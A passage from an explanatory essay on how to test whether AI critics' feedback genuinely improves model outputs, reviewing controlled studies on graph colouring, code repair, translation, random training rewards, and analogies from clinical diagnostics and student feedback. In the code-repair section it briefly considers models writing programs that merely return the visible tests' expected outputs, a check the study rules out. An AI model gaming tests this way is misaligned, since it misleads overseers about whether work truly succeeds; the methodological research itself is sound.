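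These benefits would not meet the reversed form of Messick's condition, because none arises from the critic's response to a real flaw. Researchers can measure most of them with controls. A fresh-sampling control gives the actor the original task and the same number of attempts. A placebo critique resembles a real one but has no relevant content.

### True, false and minimal feedback on graph colouring

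An early experiment of this kind used graph colouring, in which each point in a network gets one of a few colours and no two connected points may match. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave 100 networks of 10 to 17 points each to GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. GPT-4 coloured 16 correctly at the first attempt.

In the main experiment, a simple program checked every colouring perfectly by looking at each connection in turn, and GPT-4 could try again up to 15 times. GPT-4 received one of three kinds of feedback: only that the colouring was wrong, the first clash, or every clash. It solved about 40 networks with each kind. It also solved 40 when it wrote 15 separate answers with no feedback and the program picked out any correct one.

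GPT-4 did act on the feedback. When the program identified a single clash, GPT-4 removed it in the next attempt 94% of the time. It followed the feedback just as often when the pair of points identified did not clash. Recolouring a point to remove one clash can create another, which may be why acting on true feedback did not solve more networks.

The program's verdicts, however, were essential. When GPT-4 acted as its own critic, only one of its 100 final answers was correct. It had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks, but as a critic it never recognised one and nearly always reported a clash that did not exist. If a network counts as solved whenever a correct colouring appeared, as if the program had decided when to stop, the score returns to 40. The rise from 16 to 40 seems to have come from extra attempts and a reliable way to recognise success, since GPT-4's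 mostly false criticism did as well as the program's true criticism.

The experiment tested one 2023 model on one kind of puzzle, and with 100 networks it could easily have missed a benefit of several points.

### A placebo in code repair

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated the parts of the usual repair prompt, which combines the failed program, an instruction to correct it and some information about what went wrong. The experiment used three small code models and two sets of short Python tasks, and covered 290 cases in which none of a model's eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. In each condition the model wrote four new programs, and a case counted as repaired if at least one passed both the visible tests and a set of hidden tests.

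| What the model saw besides the task | Cases repaired, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| **Nothing (fresh sampling)** | 26 |
| **Failed program and test facts** | 26 |
| **Instruction to correct its solution, without the program** | 23 |
| **Test facts, without the program** | 15 |
| **Failed program and placebo** | 11 |
| **Failed program only** | 8 |

The test facts were up to six tests that the program had failed, with their inputs and required outputs. The placebo replaced them with the same number of bullet points about general programming requirements. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and the two kinds of prompt averaged almost the same length (1,483 and 1,476 characters). Every prompt that included the failed program also included the instruction to correct it.

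The facts led to 15 more repairs than the placebo, with 22 cases repaired only with the facts and 7 only with the placebo. If the content made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in favour of the facts would occur about 0.4% of the time. But the program and facts together only tied with fresh sampling.

The bottom row of the table shows how both results can be true. Models that saw only their failed program repaired 8 cases, against 26 with a clean start, so seeing the failed program seems to have hurt the models and the facts seem to have offset that harm. The models may have stuck too closely to their first idea, or the length of the prompts may have hurt them, since prompts with the program were about three times as long as those without it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. A team that ran only the placebo comparison would credit the facts with 15 repairs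 and might never notice that deleting the failed program worked just as well.

The tie does not prove that the two methods are equally good, because İşcan's estimate allows a true difference of about 13 cases in either direction. The methods also repaired mostly different cases, with 20 repaired only by fresh sampling, 20 only by the program and facts, and 6 by both. Together they repaired 46, but that took eight attempts per case, and eight fresh attempts might have repaired as many.

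The models were tiny by current standards, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and even the best conditions repaired only 9% of these difficult cases. Larger models may make much better use of test results. The advantage over the placebo was also unstable. It reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases, where one case was repaired only with the facts and three only with the placebo. İşcan then tried 69 cases that seemed more promising because the earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests. In those cases, the facts led to one more repair than the placebo.

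### Choosing a neutral placebo

A placebo critique that does harm will make any real critique look good by comparison. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared two possible placebos while training a model to correct its own answers. During training, the model saw a problem, its own first answer and a critique, and learned to write a stronger model's corrected answer. During testing, it saw only the problem.

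The team made three versions of a training set of about 10,000 problems, all with the same first answers and corrections. One version had the real critiques, another had critiques of unrelated problems, and the third had a fixed message that the answer was incorrect, with a request for a corrected solution. The scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Critiques used in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
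|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| **Generic message** | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |
| **From unrelated problems** | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |

GSM8K is a weak test here because the model already scored 85.3% before this training. On the other three benchmarks, the relevant critiques produced the highest scores and the unrelated ones the lowest. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the relevant critiques beat the unrelated ones by 13.4 points but the generic message by only 5.0. The unrelated critiques apparently misled the model, so using them as the placebo would give a much larger estimate of what good content adds than using the generic message.

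Even the smaller estimate is uncertain. AMC23 has 40 problems and AIME24 has 30, so the leads over the generic message are about two problems on AMC23 and just over one on AIME24. Averaging three training runs reduces the noise from training but not the noise from having so few questions. The consistent order on three benchmarks is some evidence that the content mattered as training material, which is a different use from helping an actor revise an answer.

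### Giving the control as many steps

If the control gets fewer attempts than the treatment, the extra attempt could explain the improvement. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, show how much this can matter. They had a model plant four kinds of error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing condition, in answers to 500 difficult questions, producing 2,000 faulty answers. Two models then revised these answers, with and without simulated user feedback about the error.

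In a follow-up, the team selected cases where Gemini 3 Flash had removed the planted error with feedback but not without it. The model then revised the failed revisions again, this time with the feedback. A judge preferred the result to the single revision without feedback by 51.0% to 37.6%, with the rest tied. But this compared two revisions with one. When the control also got a second revision, still without feedback, the judge preferred the control by 57.3% to 28.9%. If ties count as half, as in the measure of critique utility, the feedback's score falls from about 57% to 36%.

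The judge was unreliable, so the reversal does not show that the feedback was useless. In 123 cases, the second revision removed the planted error with feedback but not without it, yet the judge preferred the revision with feedback in only 34.2% of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge was rewarding general polish, which the extra revision without feedback had more opportunity to add.

The result changed when the judge was given the planted error and only had to decide whether the revision had fixed it. The judge then agreed well with human annotators, and feedback clearly helped both models. The one-step control had made feedback look better than it was and the preference judge had made it look worse, so correcting only one of these problems would have given a misleading answer.

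### Feedback that is worse than none

Some experiments compare several kinds of feedback but leave out the option of not revising. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori et al., 2026) includes that option in a study of machine translation. Seven models translated sentences from parliamentary records in six language directions, commented on each other's translations and their own, and then revised the translations. In one case, the critic pointed out that the translation had "more than any other single factor" where the German source meant "than all others combined".

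Another model then rewrote each comment in a short form and a long one. Both versions were supposed to keep the critic's score, main objection and recommendation, but the long version kept the supporting detail as well. In a check of 84 rewritten comments, 81 preserved the main objection. An automatic measure of translation quality gave these averages, on a scale where higher is better:

| Translation | Average quality |
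|---|---|
| **Original, unrevised** | 83.46 |
| **Revised after short feedback** | 83.30 |
| **Revised after the critic's own comments** | 82.13 |
| **Revised after long feedback** | 80.67 |

Short feedback beat long feedback in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction, but on average neither did better than leaving the translation alone. On a smaller set of 2,700 translations, asking for a second version with no feedback raised quality by 0.39 points.

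The gap of 0.16 between the unrevised translations and those revised with short feedback means little, because the first average covers ten times as many comments as the second. The 2.63-point gap between short and long feedback is more reliable. But the main criticism was nearly always the same in both, so most of that gap comes from something other than the quality of the criticism. The results depend on automatic measures, and human translators might rank the versions differently.

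The averages also combine very different results across language pairs. Revision with the critics' own comments raised quality by 3.29 points for German-to-Chinese translation, where the first translations were weak, but lowered it by 5.01 points for English-to-Spanish.

### When the critique contains the answer

A critic can also raise an actor's score by solving the problem for it. In the lawn problem, a critic might wrongly object to the addition in step 4 but give the correct total, 10. The actor then only has to copy the 10 to get full marks.

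Kapusuzoglu and colleagues print a real critique that gives away the answer to a problem. The problem gives the total number of electrons in a sample of nitride ions and asks for the sample's mass. The model had divided by 7, the number of electrons in a neutral nitrogen atom. The critique points out that each ion has 10, then works through the rest of the calculation to the answer, 5.605 × 10⁻³ kg. The critique is correct, but if an actor read it and answered correctly, nobody could tell whether the actor had understood the mistake or copied the last line. This critique could not have inflated the test scores in that study, because the model saw no critiques during the tests.

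The team also found that the critiques and the corrected answers shared only 5.7% of their two-word sequences. This is evidence against wholesale copying of sentences, but it does not rule out a leaked answer, which can be a single number.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some evidence about how much of the benefit depends on giving away the correction. They tested feedback that explained how to fix the planted error, feedback that only described the problem, and feedback that only said the answer was wrong. The figures are the percentages of revisions that removed the error.

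| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| **States that the answer is wrong** | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| **Describes the problem** | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| **Gives the correction** | 95.6 | 80.8 |

For Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, full feedback raised the success rate by 31.6 points. Telling the model that its answer was wrong accounts for 10.3 of these points, and describing the problem accounts for another 6.4. The remaining 14.9, almost half of the gain, appeared only when the feedback included the correction. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 3 points at each stage. The split is approximate because the team tested the two weaker kinds of feedback on fewer answers. The paper also gives two different success rates for Qwen3-8B without feedback, 49.2% in its tables and 42.7% in its text.

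Giving the correction is a legitimate part of a critic's job, and a user who wants working answers may not care how they were produced. But it is a mistake to treat the improvement as evidence that the critic can find flaws.

İşcan's test facts could also have leaked answers, because they included the required outputs. A model could have written a program that returned those outputs for those inputs, but such a program would have failed the hidden tests. When given the program and facts, models passed the visible tests in 35 cases, and in 26 of those they also passed the hidden tests. With fresh sampling, they passed the visible tests in 42 cases and also the hidden tests in 26 of those. The facts therefore did not produce an unusual number of programs that passed only the visible tests.

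Another way to detect a leak is to change the problem after the critique. If the three people in the lawn problem work for three hours instead of two, the right answer is 15. An actor that has learned not to round down can work this out, but one that has only copied the 10 cannot.

### Random rewards

The most puzzling improvements come from training with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that supply training rewards. In one of these studies, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Judged only by these gains, random rewards were almost three quarters as good as correct ones, even though they were assigned without checking the model's answers.

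In theory, random rewards should teach a model nothing. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, but random rewards push right answers down as often as up, so over many problems the pushes should cancel out. Gupta and Joshi describe this with a quantity called J:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers refused a reward)

A perfect judge has a J of 1. If each answer gets a reward with probability p, regardless of its quality, then J = 1 − p − (1 − p) = 0. A simplified analysis in one of the studies predicts that a model learns at a rate proportional to J, so it should not learn when J is 0.

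Other experiments in the survey fit this prediction fairly well. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, making J 0, the model did not improve. Uninformative rewards therefore do not improve every model in every set-up, so the result of the first experiment needs explaining.

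One explanation for the gains from random rewards is clipping, a safeguard in the training method that limits how far a single update can change the model. Suppose the limit is 20%. A step that the model takes 10% of the time can then move only between 8% and 12%. A step that it takes 90% of the time can fall no lower than 72%, but the upper limit of 108% has no effect because no probability can exceed 100%. Clipping therefore limits increases more for rare steps than for common ones, so random updates can gradually strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code. If that habit tends to produce correct answers, strengthening it would raise the score without any information from the rewards. This would also help to explain why Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

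The gains from random rewards might instead come from contamination, since many copies of old benchmark problems are on the internet and the model may have seen them before. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training of any kind might then make the model better at recalling answers it had already seen. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, although its problems are also harder.

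A third group of researchers attributes the gains to the model's strength. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and they find gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. If those models had not memorised the benchmark, contamination cannot fully explain the gains either. But strength alone does not easily explain why the gains were so much smaller on a new competition.

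The explanations are compatible, and each may be right about some of the models. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, list the question as open. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so their results are hard to compare. But they agree that a model's existing abilities can matter more than the quality of its rewards, and that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

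This affects much of the evidence on judges used in training. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model with rewards, 44 used a Qwen model. Comparisons between judges are safer than comparisons with an untrained model. Lai and colleagues, for example, trained copies of the same Qwen actor with different judges, so any improvement that did not depend on the judge should have appeared in each copy. A result such as "the actor gained 20 points with our judge" could include that kind of improvement. In the random-reward experiment, correct rewards gave a gain of 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

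### Controls for a test of usefulness

Each control removes one explanation, so a sound test needs several of them.

| What the control condition provides | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| **The task alone, with the same number of attempts** | More attempts were enough. |
| **The first answer and a request to revise it** | A second look was enough. |
| **The message "this is wrong, try again"** | The verdict was enough. |
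| **A neutral placebo of the same length and layout** | Any extra text would have helped. |
| **A specific but false objection to the same answer** | Any specific objection would have helped. |
| **The correct answer without a critique** | The critique gave away the answer. |
| **For training, random rewards for the same number of steps** | The training helped whatever the judge decided. |

The false objection is the least common of these controls and one of the most informative. A critique that beats a placebo must have some relevant content, but that content could still be wrong. If a true objection to an answer leads to more repairs than a false one of the same kind, the truth of the objection made a difference. Stechly and colleagues ran part of this comparison with their false clashes.

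The control should send the message "this is wrong" only for the answers that the critic rejected. Suppose a critic correctly rejects 50 answers out of 100 and approves the rest. If the control sends the message for all 100, the actor will spoil some of the 50 right answers, and the critic will look better because of its verdicts, even if its explanations add nothing. If the control sends the message only for the same 50 answers, the verdicts are the same, so any remaining difference comes from the text of the critiques.

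Every condition also needs the same method of recognising success. In the graph-colouring experiment, fifteen independent answers did as well as fifteen rounds of feedback because a perfect checker picked out the correct answers in both conditions. Conditions with the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of computation, since a prompt with a failed program and a long critique takes more computation than the task alone. When a model judges the results, telling it which error to look for can help, as it did with the planted errors.

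The remaining difficulty is sample size, because a good control usually leaves a small difference to measure. In the opening example, the critiques repaired 40 programs and the bare message 34. Suppose both repaired the same 27 programs, the critiques alone repaired another 13, and the message alone another 7. If the content made no difference, a split of 13 to 7 or more in the critiques' favour would still occur 13% of the time. If the critiques instead repaired the same 34 programs as the message and 6 more, that 6 to 0 split would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the totals. With 1,000 programs and a split of 130 to 70, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

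## Clinical tests and student feedback judged by their results

Long before anyone built an AI critic, psychologists and doctors ran controlled studies of whether assessments helped patients do better, since even an accurate assessment takes time and money. Medical researchers have also worked out when a study of accuracy is enough. More recently, education researchers have run trials of AI feedback to students, and some measured how the students did once the feedback stopped.

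### Treatment utility

Hayes, Nelson and Jarrett (1987), in *The Treatment Utility of Assessment: A Functional Approach to Evaluating Assessment Quality*, proposed the name "treatment utility" for the effect of a psychological assessment on the outcome of treatment. They considered this effect essential to the practical case for clinical assessment, but thought few researchers had studied it because it had been discussed under so many labels.

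*When and How Assessment Matters* (Kamphuis, Noordhof and Hopwood, 2021) describes three of the designs from the 1987 paper. Each has a counterpart for AI critics.

| Design | With patients | With an AI critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Obtained differences** | Compare the outcomes of patients who turned out to have different characteristics. | Compare the revisions of answers that turned out to have different flaws. |
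| **Manipulated assessment** | Assign patients at random to different assessment procedures. | Assign answers at random to different critics. |
| **Manipulated use** | Assess every patient in the same way, but give therapists different information. | Critique every answer in the same way, but show the actor different parts of the critique. |

Most studies compare obtained differences, meaning the outcomes of patients who differ in some characteristic. This is weak evidence for the value of an assessment, because one group might have recovered faster whatever the therapist knew. Manipulated use isolates the value of the information by giving every patient the same assessment and varying only how the results are used. Any comfort or insight from being assessed is then the same in each group. In tests of an AI critic, a placebo critique similarly controls for the effect of receiving a critique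 at all.

In 1992, Schulte and colleagues compared three treatments in 90 patients, each with a specific phobia and no other diagnosis. One group got a standard treatment based on exposure to what they feared. In the second group, therapists tailored the treatment to an analysis of the patient's own behaviour. In the third, they used a different patient's analysis, which served as something close to a placebo. The standard treatment worked best. The two tailored treatments worked equally well, so using the patient's own analysis did not improve the results.

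Kamphuis and colleagues argue that this trial had little chance of showing a benefit, because a highly effective treatment for phobias already existed and tailoring mostly led therapists away from it. The swapped analyses may also have been a poor placebo. Patients with the same disorder can have similar problems, so another patient's analysis might have been partly true. Similarly, in a test of AI critics, a critique borrowed from another answer to the same problem may describe a mistake that both answers contain.

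An assessment also can't help if every treatment works equally well. Project MATCH, a large American study of three treatments for alcohol problems, tested whether patients did better when the treatment suited their characteristics. The researchers predicted 16 such matches but found no support for 15, and the three treatments did about equally well overall. Similarly, if an actor reworks its whole answer after every objection, a more exact diagnosis from the critic would not change what the actor does.

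The wider evidence on treatment utility is mixed. A five-year Swedish follow-up of 227 women in compulsory care for drug and alcohol problems found no benefit from extended assessment over a standard intake interview, but studies of other kinds of assessment have found benefits. Kamphuis and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify how a particular assessment is supposed to help instead of asking whether assessment works in general.

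### More accurate tests and no healthier patients

In *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012) divide the route from a medical test to a patient's health into five steps. Someone carries out the test; a doctor considers the result, combines it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, and chooses a treatment; and the patient receives the treatment. A more accurate test improves only the information at the start, and the benefit can disappear at any later step.

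In one trial, PET scans identified lung cancer patients whom surgery could not help. The scans should have spared these patients an operation, but surgeons still preferred to confirm the findings with the usual operative staging, so the same share of patients had their chests opened. In another trial, a fast genetic test helped distinguish viral from bacterial chest infections. It did not speed up treatment, because doctors were unwilling to act on it alone and waited for the slower bacterial results.

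The last step can fail too. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate for a disease with no effective treatment. Such a test may not help patients, just as a critic that finds real mistakes doesn't raise the score of an actor too weak to fix them.

A more accurate test helps patients when every step from diagnosis to treatment works. Doctors who examined bladders with a fluorescent light found and treated more early cancers than doctors using white light, and significantly fewer of their patients' cancers came back.

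Tests can also affect patients' health in ways unrelated to accuracy. Patients with unexplained chest pain reported better health after diagnosis in a specialist unit than after diagnosis in an emergency department, although their treatment and their rate of heart problems were equivalent. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that this may be a "diagnostic placebo" effect, in which a thorough investigation makes people feel better. In another trial, by contrast, patients with lower back pain who had an X-ray later reported more pain than those who had only a consultation, perhaps because harmless abnormalities on the image gave them a reason to feel ill. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues therefore warn that a more accurate test does not always improve health, and that health can improve without one.

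Cook and Lineberry apply the same reasoning to exams for health professionals, which they treat as interventions with benefits, costs and harms. A certification exam may protect patients and encourage doctors to study, but it may also send competent doctors with poor exam technique on courses they don't need. They compare exams to mammograms, which produce false alarms that lead to unnecessary biopsies, yet most experts think screening does more good than harm for women aged 50 to 74.

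They consider evidence about consequences the most important kind of validity evidence, because nobody should use a test that does not help. But they agree with Cizek that this evidence does not answer the question "Are we measuring what we think we are measuring?", which they leave to the other kinds of evidence.

### Randomising patients to tests

A test-treatment trial is the direct way to find out whether a test helps. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new test or an existing one, doctors treat them based on the results, and the researchers then compare the patients' health. Some trials compare a test with no test. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) describes one in which surgical patients got either usual care or usual care plus a rapid blood-clotting test. Its main outcome was whether patients received a plasma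 transfusion, which is only a step towards better health.

Randomisation makes the groups comparable, but the trial still evaluates the test and the treatment together. The number of cures in Mehrens's example therefore could not show how accurate the PSA readings were.

These trials also have to be very large. Suppose 1,000 patients take an existing test and another 1,000 take a new one, and 100 people in each group have the disease. The existing test finds 80 of the 100 in its group, and the new one finds 90. Treatment cures half of those who receive it, and a fifth of the untreated recover on their own.

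| | Existing test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases found and cured** | 40 of 80 | 45 of 90 |
| **Cases missed that recover anyway** | 4 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| **Still ill, out of 1,000 tested** | 56 | 53 |

An ordinary trial of the treatment would compare cure rates of 50% and 20%, and about 40 patients per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A trial of the tests would need about 90,000 patients per group to detect the difference between 5.6% and 5.3%. The difference is small because the new test changes the treatment of only 10 patients in every 1,000, and the other 990 add noise. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues say trials of tests often need to be several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments.

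The same dilution affects a comparison of two AI critics, but it is easier to fix. The team can run both critics on every answer and compare revisions only where the critiques differ.

Trials are more informative when researchers also record what happens between the test and the outcome. The PET researchers tracked further tests, treatments and decisions, so they could show that the scans failed to reduce operations because surgeons strongly preferred to operate, not because the scans were wrong. Similarly, researchers evaluating a critic would record whether the actor followed its advice before concluding that the advice was bad.

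### When accuracy is enough

Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt (2009) argue in *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation* that long trials are not always necessary. They recommend designing the trial on paper first. Researchers state what the new test should achieve and whether it will replace an existing test, follow it or come before it. They then draw the path from testing to health outcomes for each group and mark every point where the paths differ. If existing evidence covers those differences, the trial is unnecessary.

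A University of Sydney group that includes Sarah Lord, Les Irwig, John Simes and Lukas Staub has set out what such evidence must show. The easiest case is a new test that is as accurate as the old one but safer or cheaper. Here it is enough to show that doctors would manage patients in much the same way. A test that gives fewer false alarms is also fairly simple to evaluate. It spares healthy people further tests or treatment, which is a benefit if those carry risks and if the harm to any patients the new test wrongly clears is acceptable.

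A test that finds more cases is harder to evaluate. The old test selected the patients for the trials that showed the treatment works, and the extra patients may have a milder or different form of the disease. Staub, Lord and colleagues, in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, name two assumptions that have to hold before anyone can apply the old trials to the new patients:

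- The treatment reduces risk by about the same proportion in the extra patients.
- The extra patients face enough risk from the disease to outweigh the harms of treatment.

The first can be true when the second is false. Imagine a drug that halves the risk of a dangerous clot but causes an equally dangerous bleed in 2% of patients. Treating 100 patients who have a 20% risk of a clot prevents 10 clots and causes 2 bleeds. Treating 100 patients who have a 2% risk prevents 1 clot and still causes 2 bleeds.

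*Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* reports that a more sensitive type of scan has led to a dramatic rise in the detection of small blood clots in the lungs. The importance of these clots is uncertain, and doctors disagree about whether many patients with them need blood thinners. Similarly, MRI scans find breast tumours that other imaging misses, and women with these findings often have more extensive surgery, but Staub and colleagues say it is unclear whether the extra surgery improves their health.

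These conditions are easy to adapt to AI critics. The table adds one more condition for cases like the one where surgeons did not act on their scans.

| For a more sensitive medical test | For a critic that finds more flaws |
|---|---|
| The extra cases it finds are real. | The extra flaws it finds are real. |
| Doctors act on its results. | The actor follows its advice. |
| Treatment works as well on the extra cases as on those in earlier trials. | The actor repairs the extra flaws as reliably as those in earlier experiments. |
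| The extra cases are serious enough to justify the risks of treatment. | The extra flaws are serious enough to justify the risk of new mistakes during revision. |
| The harm to healthy people from false alarms is acceptable. | The harm to correct answers from false objections is acceptable. |

An accuracy test is therefore enough when a critic finds flaws of a known kind and earlier experiments have shown that the actor can repair that kind of flaw without doing much damage elsewhere. Otherwise, accuracy figures can be misleading. Suppose an old critic finds the flaw in 50 of 100 flawed proofs, always a slip in the algebra, and the actor repairs 80% of these, or 40 proofs. A new critic finds the same 50 slips and also catches 30 proofs that fail to cover every case. The new critic adds 24 sound proofs if the actor repairs 80% of those 30, but only 3 if it repairs 10%.

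A team could discover this without a full trial by giving the actor a few dozen proofs with known missing cases, along with accurate critiques of them. This is equivalent to a treatment trial in the newly detected patients. The team needs trusted labels only for those proofs, not for every proof the critic will read.

Counting how often feedback changes a decision is a poor substitute for measuring whether results improve. In a US registry, PET scans changed the decision whether to treat in more than a third of patients, but Staub and colleagues point out that a change in treatment is not necessarily an improvement. Similarly, an actor that rewrites half its answer after every critique is responding to the critiques, but its answers may not be getting better.

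### AI feedback to students

Students who get AI feedback are in much the same position as an actor model that revises its work with a critic's feedback. Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, ran a randomised trial with 459 secondary students learning English as a foreign language. The students wrote an argumentative essay and then revised it, either with feedback from GPT-3.5 or with only a general instruction to revise. The design partly matches the best controls for AI critics, because the comparison group also revised. An automated scorer trained on expert ratings marked the essays.

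*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results along with those of similar trials. Students who received feedback scored on average 0.19 standard deviations higher on their revised essays than students who did not (d = 0.19). If scores follow a bell curve, an average student with feedback would rank at about the 58th percentile of the students without it. The difference in perceived usefulness was much larger, as students rated the feedback 1.19 standard deviations above the general instruction.

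Both groups then wrote a new essay on a different topic. The advantage was d = 0.13 and not statistically significant (p = 0.259). This is weak evidence that the benefit disappeared, because 0.13 is close to 0.19 and the trial was too small to distinguish them. The trial therefore showed an improvement in the earlier essay but did not show that students had become better writers.

A programming trial tested the same distinction over a whole course. Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, randomly assigned 257 first-semester students at a European university to two groups. Everyone got the standard error messages when a program failed to compile, and 129 of the students also got an explanation from GPT-4. The course had 14 modules. The explanations were available in the first half of each module, 72 tasks in all, and switched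 off for the remaining 69. These are the estimated differences between the groups, adjusted for the students' scores on a test at the start:

| Outcome | Explanations on | Explanations off |
|---|---|---|
| **Final score on a task, out of 100** | +2.9 (p = 0.041) | +1.6 (p = 0.402) |
| **Tasks solved** | +2.8 points (p = 0.061) | +1.6 points (p = 0.324) |
| **Tasks that took unusually long** | −9.8 points (p = 0.002) | +1.3 points (p = 0.645) |
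| **Tasks with seven or more attempts and no solution** | −2.5 points (p = 0.032) | +1.9 points (p = 0.196) |

Students did slightly better and wasted less time when the explanations were on. The gain in final score was larger on the hardest tasks, at 5.9 points. When the explanations were off, no difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefits did not last.

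The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for final scores than for time and fruitless attempts. The estimated gain in final scores after the explanations stopped was 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.9, so the true gain could still have been 2.9 points. The advantages in time and fruitless attempts, by contrast, turned into slight disadvantages. Because the trial measured eight outcomes, one or two of the weaker results in the first column could be due to chance, though the saving in time is unlikely to be.

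One of the explanations suggests why students might not have learned much. It identified a missing semicolon, gave an instruction to add one at the end of a particular line, and ended with the rule that every C# statement needs one. Zhou and colleagues designed the explanations to guide students without giving explicit corrections, but a student could follow this one without reading the rule. The critique was correct, and following it fixed the program whether or not the student later remembered the rule.

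Other trials have found some benefits that carried over to later tasks. In one that Chen and colleagues summarise, Pankiewicz and Baker gave some of 248 students AI explanations of their programming errors, then switched the explanations off for a final test two months after the first. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but the students who had used the explanations finished in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the others. In another trial, by Kinder and colleagues, 269 trainee teachers judged a case and got either GPT-4 feedback on their own answer or a fixed explanation written by experts. On a new case, those who had received the personal feedback justified their decisions slightly better, but their decisions were no more accurate. Because the other group had received a good explanation, the trial measured the benefit of personal feedback over a fixed explanation rather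 than over no feedback.

### A better output now or a better author later

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking performance with AI help for a lasting ability. They propose that evaluations measure what people can do without the AI after using it. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal. The change can be measured from what the person could do before using the AI, which suits claims about lasting change, or from what they could do unaided at the same moment, which suits claims about immediate help.

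Suppose a student solves 50% of problems alone at the start of term and 75% with an AI critic. At the end of term, the student solves 60% alone. The critic's immediate help raised the score by 25 points, and the student's own ability rose by 10. But if similar students who never used the critic reached 65%, the critic may have held the student back by 5 points. Comparing the student's final score only with the earlier one would attribute everything the course taught to the critic, so a claim about lasting benefit needs a control group as well as a test without the AI.

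Whether a critique can improve an AI actor or only its current answer depends on whether the actor is trained. Reading a critique in the prompt and revising one answer does not change the model. Unless the system saves the critique, it won't help with the next problem, so any improvement in the current answer is the only benefit to measure. An actor trained with a critic can improve permanently. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested for this by withholding critiques from their trained model.

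Testing the author alone on new problems also guards against leaked answers. But the author could still improve for reasons unrelated to the critiques' accuracy. For example, false critiques could teach the author a lasting habit of checking every answer twice. A lack of lasting gain also doesn't count against the critic's accuracy. The missing semicolon was a real error even if the student forgets the rule and needs to be corrected again.

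## The argument from good results to trust, premise by premise

A team that wants to rely on a critic because it has worked well so far needs an argument with four premises:

1. Outputs improved when the actor used the critic.
2. The content of the critiques caused the improvement.
3. The best explanation of the improvement is that the critic detects real flaws.
4. The new cases resemble the tested ones.

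If all four premises are true, the team has good reason to trust the critic on the new cases. But someone who is 80% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Suppose a research group has an actor write 200 proofs in fields its members know well, and experts find that 100 are correct. The actor revises the proofs with a critic's help, and now 140 are correct. The group wants to use the same critic on proofs that none of its members can follow.

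### Whether the critiques improved the proofs

The rise from 100 to 140 is only as trustworthy as the grading. If the group had saved money by using an AI judge that favours long proofs, some of the 40 extra passes might be due to length alone. Experts can settle this by grading a random sample of proofs from both versions without knowing which version produced each one.

Even a real improvement may not be caused by the content of the critiques. The evidence for premise 2 comes from controls, such as placebo critiques and false objections.

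### Whether the critic detects real flaws

A critique's content can help without describing a real flaw. A critic may solve the problem and reveal the answer, or it may tell every actor to check the special cases, which is good advice for most proofs. Premises 1 and 2 would then be true and premise 3 false.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a similar inference about people. A layperson watches two experts debate, and one rebuts every point the other makes without being rebutted in return. The layperson can't judge the rebuttals but may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more, because that would explain the performance. Goldman adds that the inference is delicate, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are.

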